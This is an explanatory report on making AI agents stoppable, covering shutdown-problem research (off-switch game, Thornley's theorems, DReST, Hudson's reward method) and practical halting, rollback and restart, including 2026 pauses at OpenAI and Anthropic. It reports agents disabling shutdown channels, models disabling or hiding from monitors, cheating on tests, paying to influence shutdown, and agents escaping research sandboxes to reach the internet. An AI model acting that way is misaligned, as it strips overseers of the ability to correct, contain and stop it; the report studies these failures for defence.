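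Whether the robot learns the wrong lesson depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard ones. Both keep an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action the robot receives a reward *r*, reaches a new situation *s′*, and moves its estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning's target is *r* + *γ* × (the value of the best action available in *s′*).
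- Sarsa's target is *r* + *γ* × (the value of the action the robot actually takes in *s′*).

The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. For simplicity, this example sets it to 1 and gives no reward for stepping outside. The robot's best action once outside is to fetch a box, worth 10. Q-learning uses that 10 even on rainy days, so the robot still prefers going outside to staying indoors for 6 points. Sarsa uses 10 on dry days and 0 on rainy ones, which averages 5. The Sarsa robot therefore learns to stay indoors, where nobody interrupts it.

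A small change to the target fixes Sarsa. When a person forces an action, the algorithm uses the value of the action the robot would have chosen. The average returns to 10, and the interruptions no longer affect what the robot learns.

Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from learning the behaviour that would be best without them. Q-learning meets this definition only if the agent explores enough. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the probability of obeying an interruption must therefore start below 1 and rise towards 1 as the agent learns. When several agents learn together, interruptions can also change what the group learns.

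Safe interruptibility only removes a bias in learning. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, notes that it requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. An agent that can reason about its own off switch may still conclude that disabling the switch would help, as in the coffee example. Because interruptions can bias learning, developers who retrain an agent on records of its work should check how they score interrupted runs.

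### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about what people want can give a machine a positive reason to accept shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) shows this with one robot and one human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but does not know how good the action is.

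Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's options are:

- Act at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for a human who never makes a mistake: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is best because the human blocks the bad action and allows the good one. Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, both for good actions and for bad ones. Waiting is then worth

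0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

This equals 4, the value of acting at once, when *e* is 1/3. If the human makes mistakes more often than that, the robot does better by ignoring the human. Supervisors who are tired, hurried or used to false alarms could plausibly make mistakes that often.

The incentive to wait also depends on the robot's doubt. If *p* is the probability that the action is good, waiting is better than acting at once by

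20(1 − *p*)(1 − *e*) − 10*pe*.

The first part is the harm the human prevents by stopping bad actions, and the second is the benefit lost when the human stops good ones. As the robot becomes more confident, the first part shrinks:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate at which the incentive to wait vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
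| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting for a human, even a perfect one, and loses 10*e* if the human can make mistakes. If the robot is certain but wrong, it has no reason to listen to the person who could correct it.

Wrongly blocking a good action is usually the less serious mistake for an operator, but it is the one that weakens this robot's reason to defer. In the first example, if the human lets every bad action through, waiting is still worth 4, so the robot is no worse off for waiting. If the human catches every bad action but wrongly blocks more than half of the good ones, waiting becomes the worse choice.

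Later work relaxed the original assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who communicates preferences and a robot that learns from them. It confirms that the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but that it defers to a human who makes mistakes only if the robot is uncertain.

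The usual way of collecting preferences may also make people look less reliable than they are. Developers often ask people which of two language model answers is better, without letting them say that the two are not comparable. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that people forced to choose this way look irrational to the system, because they may answer differently the next time. The system then has less reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they cannot choose.

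The main weakness of the off-switch game is its assumption that the robot is already trying to do what is best for the human. Hudson points out that building such a system is itself a difficult unsolved problem. No one has shown that language models weigh up shutdown in this way either. The game is more useful as advice to designers to avoid systems that are sure of their own judgement than as a prediction of what a particular model will do.

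### Thornley's three theorems

Most agents will not have such a convenient goal. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard:

1. An agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers the opposite will try to cause it.
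2. An agent that discriminates well enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. The more patient the agent is, the more it will pay to influence the button.

A calculation illustrates the first theorem. Suppose that carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and being shut down is worth 4. If the agent does nothing, someone will press the button with probability 0.5, but the agent can reduce this probability to 0.1. That raises its expected value by (0.5 − 0.1) × (10 − 4) = 2.4, so it will interfere if doing so loses it less than 2.4 in other ways.

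The second theorem rules out an apparent solution, which is to make the agent value shutdown and carrying on equally. Any small change in the agent's prospects would make it prefer one to the other. Suppose a claims agent is exactly indifferent between shutting down now and settling 40 more claims. If it is useful, it prefers settling 41 claims to settling 40, so it also prefers settling 41 to shutting down.

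Patience matters because an agent may have to give up reward now to influence a button press later. Suppose the gain of 2.4 is 20 steps away. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values it at about 0.3 today and will give up very little for it, while one with a discount factor of 0.99 values it at almost 2. Long projects require patience, so the agents best suited to them also have the strongest reason to plan ahead against shutdown.

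Thorstad challenges the first theorem's assumption that the agent cares only about results and not about whether it has tampered with the button. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running, but also prefer obeying a request to stop over defying it. The request is also evidence, since people who urgently ask a system to stop have probably seen a danger. A system that takes this evidence seriously may conclude that shutting down is better.

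This reply depends on the agent caring about what people want, as the off-switch game does. Thorstad's conclusion is also limited to existential catastrophes, where the request to stop would be emphatic and the reasons for it strong. An engineer who pauses an agent because of an ambiguous alert sends a much weaker signal. Thornley doubts that developers could reliably train an aversion to tampering case by case.

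### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley proposes giving up completeness, the assumption that an agent can rank any two outcomes or call them equal. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone may have no preference between a career in nursing and one in music, and still have none if the nursing salary rises by £100. If they had valued the two careers exactly equally, the extra money would have made them prefer nursing.

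The agent would prefer one history to another only if both were the same length. It would prefer settling 41 claims by noon to settling 40 by noon, but would have no preference between either of those and a longer history that ends at midnight. It should therefore work well for as long as it runs, without giving anything up to run for longer or shorter.

A training method called DReST is meant to produce such agents. An agent plays the same game many times, and its reward shrinks when it repeats a length it has already chosen. It does best by choosing every length equally often and collecting as much as possible in each. Thornley and colleagues, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), first tried this on simple agents that collect coins in a grid. They measured two properties:

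- Neutrality is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each length. With two possible lengths, choosing each half the time scores 1, the maximum, and choosing one of them 90 per cent of the time scores 0.47.
- Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of the game it ends up playing.

The agents learnt to score well on both. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the work to larger neural networks and to language models. Depending on the algorithm, the grid agents were 11 or 18 per cent more useful than conventionally trained ones in tests. The researchers also put language models in an unfamiliar setting where they could pay to influence when shutdown happened:

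| Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | Fell from 0.62 to 0.30 | Fell from 0.42 to 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which paying was the likeliest answer | Fell from 0.59 to 0.01 | Fell from 0.53 to 0.00 |

The first row matters more to an operator, although the second looks like a near-complete success. A language model picks its answers partly at random, so an answer that is never the most likely can still come up often. After training, Qwen would still have given something up to influence its shutdown about three times in ten. Another edition of the work, *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, covers four language models. The share of their answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than for conventionally trained models, and 17 to 27 points lower where they had little to gain.

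Thorstad objects that the method sacrifices performance, a loss he calls a safety tax. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game or 100 in a longer one. A conventional agent extends the game and collects 100. A neutral agent picks each length half the time and averages 50.5, yet it gets a perfect usefulness score because its result at each length is compared only with the most it could have collected at that length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. The loss is acceptable if running longer means evading a stop, but a neutral agent would be equally unwilling to make an effort to gain extra time that its operator would gladly allow.

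Hudson raises a different problem. Because the agent compares only histories of equal length, it plans for long histories as if they were certain to happen. It may therefore prepare for the time after a stop command even when it has only a tiny chance of still running then.

### Giving the stop command absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues keep the agent's preferences about its tasks and rank obedience above all of them. The simplest method, adding a large bonus for obeying, cannot guarantee that ranking, because a long enough list of tasks can outweigh any bonus the designer chooses. Suppose each open claim is worth up to 10 to the insurer's agent and obeying a stop is worth 100. The agent obeys with three claims open, when ignoring the stop gains at most 30, but may not with 11 open, when it could gain 110.

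An infinite bonus does not work either. Infinity plus 5 is the same as infinity plus 8, so the agent could not tell a good way of doing its job from a bad one. The solution is a lexicographic order, like the order of words in a dictionary. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the current command, and compares their task value only if they tie, so no number of claims can outweigh a stop.

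The agent must also prefer to shut down when a person tells it to, and otherwise prefer to keep working. If the training examples do not record what the person asked for, the agent will learn whichever preference was more common in them, and will either avoid shutdown in general or seek it. Benavoli and colleagues would therefore build the priority in and let the agent learn only the value of its tasks.

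Absolute priorities are often impractical because actions have uncertain effects. A car that puts "do not kill" above everything else could never drive, since any journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think a stop command mostly avoids this problem because its meaning is clear, as long as something else makes the halt safe, such as a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. In a language model, however, developers instil priorities mainly through training examples and written instructions, which do not guarantee that a priority will always outweigh everything else.

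This model also begins after the person has decided whether to give the command. An agent could obey every order and still hide evidence that would have led the person to stop it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) therefore ranks several duties above the task, including keeping the off switch usable and telling the truth. It also proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are independent, so a corrigible agent may do harm because its operator tells it to, and a beneficial one may refuse to stop.

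Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt (2023) built a similar concern into a definition, shutdown instructability. As Hudson summarises it, the agent must meet three conditions:

- It shuts down when someone asks.
- It keeps that person well enough informed to ask when shutdown would be beneficial.
- It makes sure that shutting down does no harm.

An AI insurance agent that conceals failed payments but halts at once on request would meet only the first condition. One that halts instantly, halfway through a transfer, might fail the third. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a looser definition that only requires the agent to shut down eventually, and acknowledges that such an agent might resist for a while or try to influence the decision. Carey and Everitt's definition rules this out, so it is a better standard for an operator, though harder to check.

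### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson's method first gives the agent a way to refuse shutdown without penalty, so the agent no longer needs to spend resources or act deviously to avoid being stopped. The method then changes the reward. For each action, the agent receives the value it predicts that action would have if it refused shutdown, plus a small bonus if it accepts. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses, so it has nothing to gain from protecting its future.

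Suppose an agent is heading for a target and can make a detour to disable the shutdown signal. With a bonus of 1 and otherwise invented values, its options look like this:

| Action | Original reward | Changed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Disable the signal first and refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Disable the signal first and accept shutdown | 8 | 9 |
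| Go straight to the target and accept shutdown | 3 | 11 |

Under the original reward, the agent refuses to be stopped, but under the new one it goes straight to the target and accepts any stop on the way. Taking the detour never increases its reward, because refusing already carried no penalty.

Hudson tested this in a small grid, with 64 training runs for each of five set-ups. The route to the target crossed two tiles, each of which sent a shutdown signal 90 per cent of the time. One was an authorised channel and the other was not, and the agent could press a button to disable either. When both tiles were active at the start, the results were:

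| Training set-up | Accepted an authorised shutdown | Disabled the authorised channel |
|---|---|---|
| Hudson's method | 89% | 3% |
| Conventional training | 6% | 11% |
| Small reward for accepting | 6% | 11% |
| Large reward for accepting | 9% | 11% |
| Agent unable to refuse | 0% | 63% |

Hudson's figure is close to the maximum, because the tile sent no signal in a tenth of cases. When the unauthorised tile was already off, acceptance was 92 per cent, while no other set-up reached 10 per cent. When no authorised signal could arrive, the method's agents reached the target every time, so accepting shutdown had not made them worse at the task.

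The last row is the most instructive for anyone building controls. The designers made refusal impossible but left the button that disabled the channel within the agent's reach, and in most runs the agent learnt to press it. In a second experiment, agents picked fruit, and picking supervised fruit could trigger a change of goal. Agents that could not refuse the change also found a way to prevent it, mostly learning to avoid the supervised fruit.

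A third experiment changed only the prompts given to three language models. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and the prompt warned that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of cases. With a prompt that described the changed goal, this fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The prompt made the models willing to be caught and stopped, but they still cheated about as often as before.

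Hudson expects training to instil the goal more firmly than a prompt does, but has not yet shown this for language models. The method also requires reasonable predictions of what would happen after a refusal, and it makes tampering unattractive only if the agent loses something by it. Even an agent that accepts every stop can do serious damage before anyone tells it to stop. Whoever controls the authorised channel can also use the agent for bad ends, so the rules on who may give orders still matter.

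### An agent whose main goal is to be shut down

The proposals so far try to make an agent obedient or neutral. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops a stranger idea, already suggested by other researchers, of giving the AI the primary goal of being shut down. The AI would do useful work only when it could not get itself shut down. This deliberately breaks Thornley's rule that an agent should not cause its own shutdown.

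The agent works inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. The inner one is just weak enough for a dangerously capable system to escape, and a simple, reliable off switch is outside it. The outer one is as strong as possible. An agent of ordinary ability cannot reach the switch, so it does its job. If it becomes more capable than its developers expected, it breaks out of the inner sandbox, presses the switch and stops.

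For each ability that worries them, developers would have to give the agent an easy way to shut itself down. For unrestricted internet access, they could set up a public website that shuts the agent down on its first visit and tell the agent about it. For the ability to manipulate people, they could supply puzzles about human psychology that shut the agent down when solved and are easier than manipulating a person. If they overlook a dangerous ability, an agent that has it may be left without an easy way to shut itself down, and may use that ability on the outside world to get itself shut down.

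The goal also has to be precise. An AI that pursues shutdown regardless of the consequences might cause great destruction to ensure it, or first build other systems to keep itself off. Conitzer would specify a quick shutdown with little effect on the world, but training may not produce exactly the goal developers intend. For example, an agent previously trained to finish every task might postpone its shutdown until it had finished its second objective.

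Another weakness is that if a useful system keeps shutting itself down, its owners may strengthen the inner sandbox until the shutdowns stop. That would remove the protection just when the system is showing dangerous abilities. Conitzer presents the idea as a backup to other safety methods and has not tested it. One advantage over the off-switch game is that no human has to notice the danger.

### Why external controls still have to work alone

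None of these methods has made a frontier agent in everyday use reliably accept shutdown. The best results come from small gridworlds, from changing the prompt, or from language models that still paid to influence their shutdown in a large share of cases. Perez likewise concludes that engineers have made real progress on resistance to shutdown but have not found a robust solution. Operators should therefore design external controls that work without the agent's cooperation.

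Training a system to accept being stopped is still worthwhile, because it reduces how often the system attacks the external controls. Suppose an agent interferes with 30 per cent of stops, and the controls withstand 95 per cent of its attempts. Then 1.5 per cent of stops fail. If training cuts interference to 1 per cent, only 0.05 per cent fail, or one in 2,000. The benefit will be smaller if training removes only the clumsy attempts, because the controls will withstand a smaller share of the skilful ones that remain.

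External controls can also cause the resistance they are meant to overcome. When Hudson's agents could not refuse a stop order, they learnt to disable the channel that carried it. This gives the insurer another reason to keep the whole path of a stop order, from the monitoring to the stop service, out of its claims agent's reach. If the agent can interfere with that path, later training may reward it for doing so.

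The insurer can ask the agent's developer whether training included stop requests and how it scored interrupted runs. A good answer is a reason to expect less trouble, but not a reason to give the agent wider permissions or remove a stopping point. When an engineer orders a stop, the system should tell the agent only if the agent needs to put its work in order first. The system should then set a short deadline and halt the running program when it passes, whether or not the agent has agreed.

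## Stopping safely, undoing the effects and restarting

Halting an AI agent prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones. After the insurer stops its claims agent, the wrong payments are still in people's bank accounts and the altered records are still in the database. Perez calls these effects the blind spot of stopping, because they remain wherever the halt takes place. Someone still has to put the system in a harmless state, repair the damage, keep essential work going and decide whether the agent may run again.

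### Reaching a safe state

Suppose a chemical reactor holds a mixture that gives off heat as it reacts, and pumps circulate water to cool it. If someone cuts the power to the whole plant, the pumps stop but the reaction continues. The pressure rises, and the vessel may release the toxic gas that the operator wanted to contain. A sequenced shutdown avoids this by keeping each part running for as long as something else depends on it:

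1. Stop feeding in new material.
2. Keep cooling the mixture until the reaction dies down.
3. Lower the pressure.
4. Cut the power.

If the staff and the automatic equipment both fail to carry out this sequence, relief valves and physical barriers limit the damage. Under American workplace law, a court that halts dangerous work may not exclude the people needed to shut it down in a safe and orderly way. An AI operator that revokes every credential at once can cause the problem this rule prevents, because it may lock out the engineers who have to clean up.

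The insurer can stop its agent in a similar order. It stops accepting new claims, suspends the payment connector, lets each copy finish or cancel its current step, and then halts all the copies. A database can usually group changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do, but this guarantee doesn't extend across two separate systems. If a copy of the agent instructs the bank and halts before it marks the claim as paid, the agent may pay the claim again after a restart. To prevent this, the insurer can number every payment and have the connector reject any number it has already used.

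An orderly shutdown takes time that a hostile agent could use. If the agent is attacking its controls, the operator should halt it at once and accept the extra repair work.

The safe state also has to last. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut it down. The air brakes gradually lost pressure, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died. Similarly, someone unaware of an incident may restart an AI agent or remove the network block that contains it. The operator should lock these settings and record who may change them.

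The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to halt "in a safe state" but does not define one. Perez found no law that sets the order of a shutdown, and only China's 2026 measures on human-like AI require a provider that stops its service to store the records. Operators therefore have to define a safe state themselves. For the claims agent, it could mean that no copy is running, no queued payment can go out, none of the agent's credentials work, and urgent claims reach a person.

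### The order of work after a halt

The work then follows roughly this order:

1. Confirm that the system has reached its safe state.
2. Revoke its access, including any credentials it created or passed to other programs.
3. Preserve the logs, the agent's working memory and the exact version of the model.
4. Find actions still in progress, such as scheduled jobs, queued payments and instructions to other agents.
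5. Undo what can be undone.
6. Compensate people for the rest.
7. Notify everyone affected.

Preserving evidence comes before repair because repairs can destroy evidence. Cutting the power can corrupt logs, and reinstalling a program can erase them. In early July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt a shared software service and, as a side effect, wiped the message board its agents had set up there.

OpenAI later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident. Quarantine keeps the weights available to investigators but out of ordinary use, whereas deleting them would destroy evidence. A customer such as the insurer does not hold the weights of a hosted model, so it should ask the developer to keep that version.

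Notification is last on the list because a full account takes time, but a short warning may have to go out first, since someone whose password the agent has stolen needs to change it immediately. OpenAI notified Hugging Face once it had connected its agents to the break-in. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Many of them could not otherwise have learned which intruder to look for in their logs.

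### What can be undone

| Effect | Example | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent closes a customer's account by mistake | Reopen it from the saved record | A short interruption |
| Costly to reverse | The agent sells a customer's shares | Buy them back | Fees, tax and any rise in the price |
| Irreversible | The agent emails medical records to strangers | Ask them to delete the emails, and compensate the patient | The strangers may have read them |

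An effect can move down this table with time. A payment is easy to cancel while it is queued and harder to recover once it arrives, and it may be lost permanently if the recipient spends it and disappears. Preparation can also make an effect reversible, as when the operator has a backup of a deleted file that the agent could not reach. Perez wants institutions to keep essential records offline and practise restoring them. He would also give individuals a right to a "vault", a separate store for copies of their own medical and financial records.

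Restoring an earlier version of the data is called a rollback. Suppose the claims agent makes 700 wrong changes to the database in an hour, while staff make 300 correct ones. A rollback to the start of the hour removes all 1,000, and staff have to redo their 300. Reversing only the agent's changes avoids this, but the log has to show who made each change and what the record contained before.

A rollback does not undo what other systems have already done with the wrong data. If the agent changed a customer's address and a cheque went to the wrong address, correcting the record will not bring back the cheque. Investigators therefore have to trace each wrong record to the letters, payments and decisions that relied on it.

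### Delays and staged commitments

Perez proposes that the law require a delay between certain instructions and their irreversible effects. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, a storage service could keep deleted files recoverable, and an email system could wait before sending a message.

A delay has to be longer than the time it takes to notice the problem and stop it. The insurer's connector sends 12 payments a minute. If a fault makes every payment wrong and the insurer suspends the connector after 45 minutes, the results are:

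| Delay before each payment leaves | Wrong payments sent | Wrong payments still cancellable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 540 | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 180 | 360 |
| 60 minutes | 0 | 540 |

However, the delay makes every customer wait, including those with genuine claims. It also achieves nothing if nobody notices the fault until the next day. Perez would limit such delays to actions whose possible harm justifies them, with exceptions where waiting is itself dangerous. For example, the insurer might exempt payments for emergency accommodation after a fire.

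A staged commitment divides a large action into parts, with a check after each one. An agent updating 100,000 customer records could start with 100, then do 1,000, then 10,000, and then the rest. If it gets every record wrong, staff will have only 100 to repair. Rare errors may not appear in the early stages, however. If the agent damages one record in 5,000 at random, there is about an 80 per cent chance that the first 1,100 records contain no error. The third stage would contain two on average, so the check after it matters more.

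### What fails when a widely used model disappears

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from every customer for 19 days. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a sudden loss could disrupt customers' work overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security said smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few models. He soundly advises companies to list the important processes that use AI, the provider behind each one, and the data and systems connected to it, though both men work for companies that sell security products.

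Shared dependence also makes backup plans fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated when essential institutions rely on the same models or infrastructure. Two hospitals that plan to help each other in an emergency can't do so if both lose the same model at the same time. If thousands of companies switch to one rival model at once, it may not have enough capacity.

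An operator can prepare several kinds of fallback:

| Fallback | When it helps | When it fails | What to keep ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | The fault is new to the current version | Both versions have the fault | Access to the old version, with prompts that suit it |
| Another supplier's model | One developer withdraws its models | The supplier uses the same cloud or has no spare capacity | A contract, reserved capacity and a working connection |
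| Conventional software | Cases are routine | Cases need judgement | Rules that match current policy |
| Manual work | AI is unavailable or untrustworthy | There are too few trained staff | Staff, printed instructions and offline records |

A fallback that starts automatically can undermine a stop. The insurer's standby model is useful in an ordinary outage, but if the fault is in the program or the agent's permissions, the standby model will continue the damage. During an incident, a person should decide whether to start the fallback and should give it narrower permissions.

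### Fallbacks without AI

Perez argues that some fallbacks should not use AI, because a second AI system may have the same weakness as the first, or the same attacker may control both. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are normal in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. If some attempts to stop an AI system will fail, society has to be able to withstand the results.

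Perez would require equipment in homes and workplaces to have a clearly marked manual control that anyone can use without a password. In his example, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child who has no account. An ordinary switch would let the child turn the oven off.

Hospitals, banks and utilities would have a duty to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as assessing which patients need urgent care, authorising payments or supplying water. Each sector would set its own minimum. The regulator would need a similar plan so it could keep working without the systems it might order others to stop. According to Perez, existing emergency planning rules do not require institutions to be able to deliver their services without AI.

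The main objection is the cost of having people do the agent's work. Suppose the claims agent settles 12 claims a minute for eight hours a day, or 5,760 a day. If a trained employee can settle 40 a day, replacing the agent would take 144 people. The insurer might be able to spare 36, who could settle 1,440 claims a day, a quarter of the usual number. Perez's proposal makes this more manageable because the insurer needs to handle only urgent claims, such as those from people who cannot live in their homes.

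The other claims would still pile up. In a 19-day outage, the backlog would reach 82,080 claims. If the agent then ran at 18 claims a minute, just below the 20 payments a minute that would trigger throttling, it would need another 28.5 days to clear them. The insurer should include this period in its staffing plan, because managers with a growing backlog will be tempted to restart the agent too early.

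### Conditions for restarting

No law in Perez's survey specifies who may authorise an AI system's return or what evidence they need. An operator can set five conditions in advance:

1. Investigators have found the cause.
2. Engineers have fixed it and tested the fix.
3. The system returns to limited use first.
4. Staff monitor it more closely than before.
5. People outside the team that wants it back approve each step.

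OpenAI's restart in early July failed on the first two. Its security team blocked a known way of gaining extra access and rebuilt the shared service before the tests resumed. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board by a different method. The team had fixed specific weaknesses without understanding why the agents were looking for them.

OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some complicated forms of cheating, and that agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. Before the incident, the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A better fix would therefore also change the training and give agents an acceptable way to abandon a task.

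To test a fix, engineers should first reproduce the original failure, then confirm that the fix prevents it, and then try variations of the failure. If they can't reproduce the failure, a successful test means little. If they never find the cause, the operator can bring back a narrower system without the permission that made the harm possible.

Restarting a system with limited access can reveal problems that tests miss. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI restored access to a model for long-running tasks for a limited group of its own staff. The first controls were deliberately cautious, and the company adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI said it had found and closed gaps before giving more people access, and had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards since restoring the model.

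The rarer the failure, the longer this stage should last. If a system completes *n* independent runs without a failure, the operator can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. To show that fewer than one run in 10,000 is dangerous, the operator needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, or 60 days at 500 runs a day. If the monitoring catches only half of the dangerous runs, the operator needs about 60,000 runs, or 120 days. Replaying old cases with the payment connector switched off is faster, but the agent may behave differently when its actions have real effects.

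These figures do not apply to a system that hides its aims, because it may behave well until it regains access. Gruetzemacher therefore wants people to remove the threat, including any dormant copies, before they lift containment. Otherwise they will be back in the situation they were in before the stop.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic paused and resumed

In the second half of 2026, the two companies paused several kinds of work involving pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. Inference means running the model.

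| Dates in 2026 | What stopped | Stated condition or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| From late July | OpenAI's inference on research clusters where models could run code or use tools with internet access | Each workload had to be safe to resume |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Strengthen and attack-test the research environments, and extend monitoring |
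| Still on hold on 18 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Gather more evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal inference on frontier models | Test the defences, fix the weaknesses, and improve monitoring and shutdown |
| November to at least January 2027 | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | Improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights |
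| Announced on 30 November | Anthropic's general release of new advanced models | Let safety and security measures keep up with development |

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI first restored a restricted way for models to run code, then reviewed each workload separately. It prioritized safety and alignment work when moving projects to more secure environments. Work on its Astra models that did not meet the new standard stayed paused.

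Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that research on customer products continued during the pause. The pause was therefore easier for customers than losing a model they used would have been, and it provides little evidence about how well they would cope with that loss.

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their closed environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before resuming 11 days later with internet access blocked.

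This restart had a better basis than the one in July because OpenAI had looked for new routes as well as closing known ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. But this doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or easy to detect.

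On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities from a separate review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before training the next generation. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This competition is also a reason to doubt that a company will extend a pause if the conditions for ending it have not been met.

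Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, though Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic reported fixing more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems during the delay, but that figure does not indicate how many serious ones remain.

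*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on the same day Anthropic also confirmed it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Outsiders do not always learn of such decisions at the time. Perez notes that Anthropic did not disclose until August that it had rolled back some training in February and frozen some training environments in April.

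Most of the published conditions state aims without setting thresholds. "More evidence of alignment", for example, does not specify how much evidence would be enough. Each company also decides for itself whether it has met its conditions. A company could publish the tests a model must pass before work resumes and let an outside evaluator confirm the results.

### The return of the Boeing 737 MAX

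Aviation is a more demanding model. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, it let aircraft in flight continue to their next planned landing. The safe state for an aircraft is on the ground, so the order had to allow time to land.

The problem involved automated flight-control software, its interaction with a sensor and the pilots, and how regulators had certified the aircraft. So returning the aircraft to service required new software, pilot training, regulatory review and recertification. The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, but each aircraft still needed the specified corrections before it could fly again.

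The FAA required proof that the risk was gone before the aircraft could fly again, without setting a return date in advance or requiring the accident investigation to be finished. It had done the same with the Boeing 787, which it grounded in 2013 after two battery incidents and allowed to fly again once airlines had modified the batteries by an approved method.

| | Boeing 737 MAX | OpenAI's pause in September 2026 |
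|---|---|---|
| Who approved the return? | A public regulator | The company |
| What had to change? | Software, training and certification | Software flaws, network restrictions, monitoring and shutdown |
| How long did it last? | 20 months | 11 days |
| Who lost a service? | Airlines and passengers | Mainly the company's own researchers |

OpenAI's shorter pause does not prove that it restarted too soon, because its models were in a research environment and it could stop them again quickly, while a faulty aircraft carries passengers. The more useful difference is that Boeing needed the FAA's approval to return its aircraft to service. Outside approval does not guarantee safety, though, since the FAA had also certified the original design.

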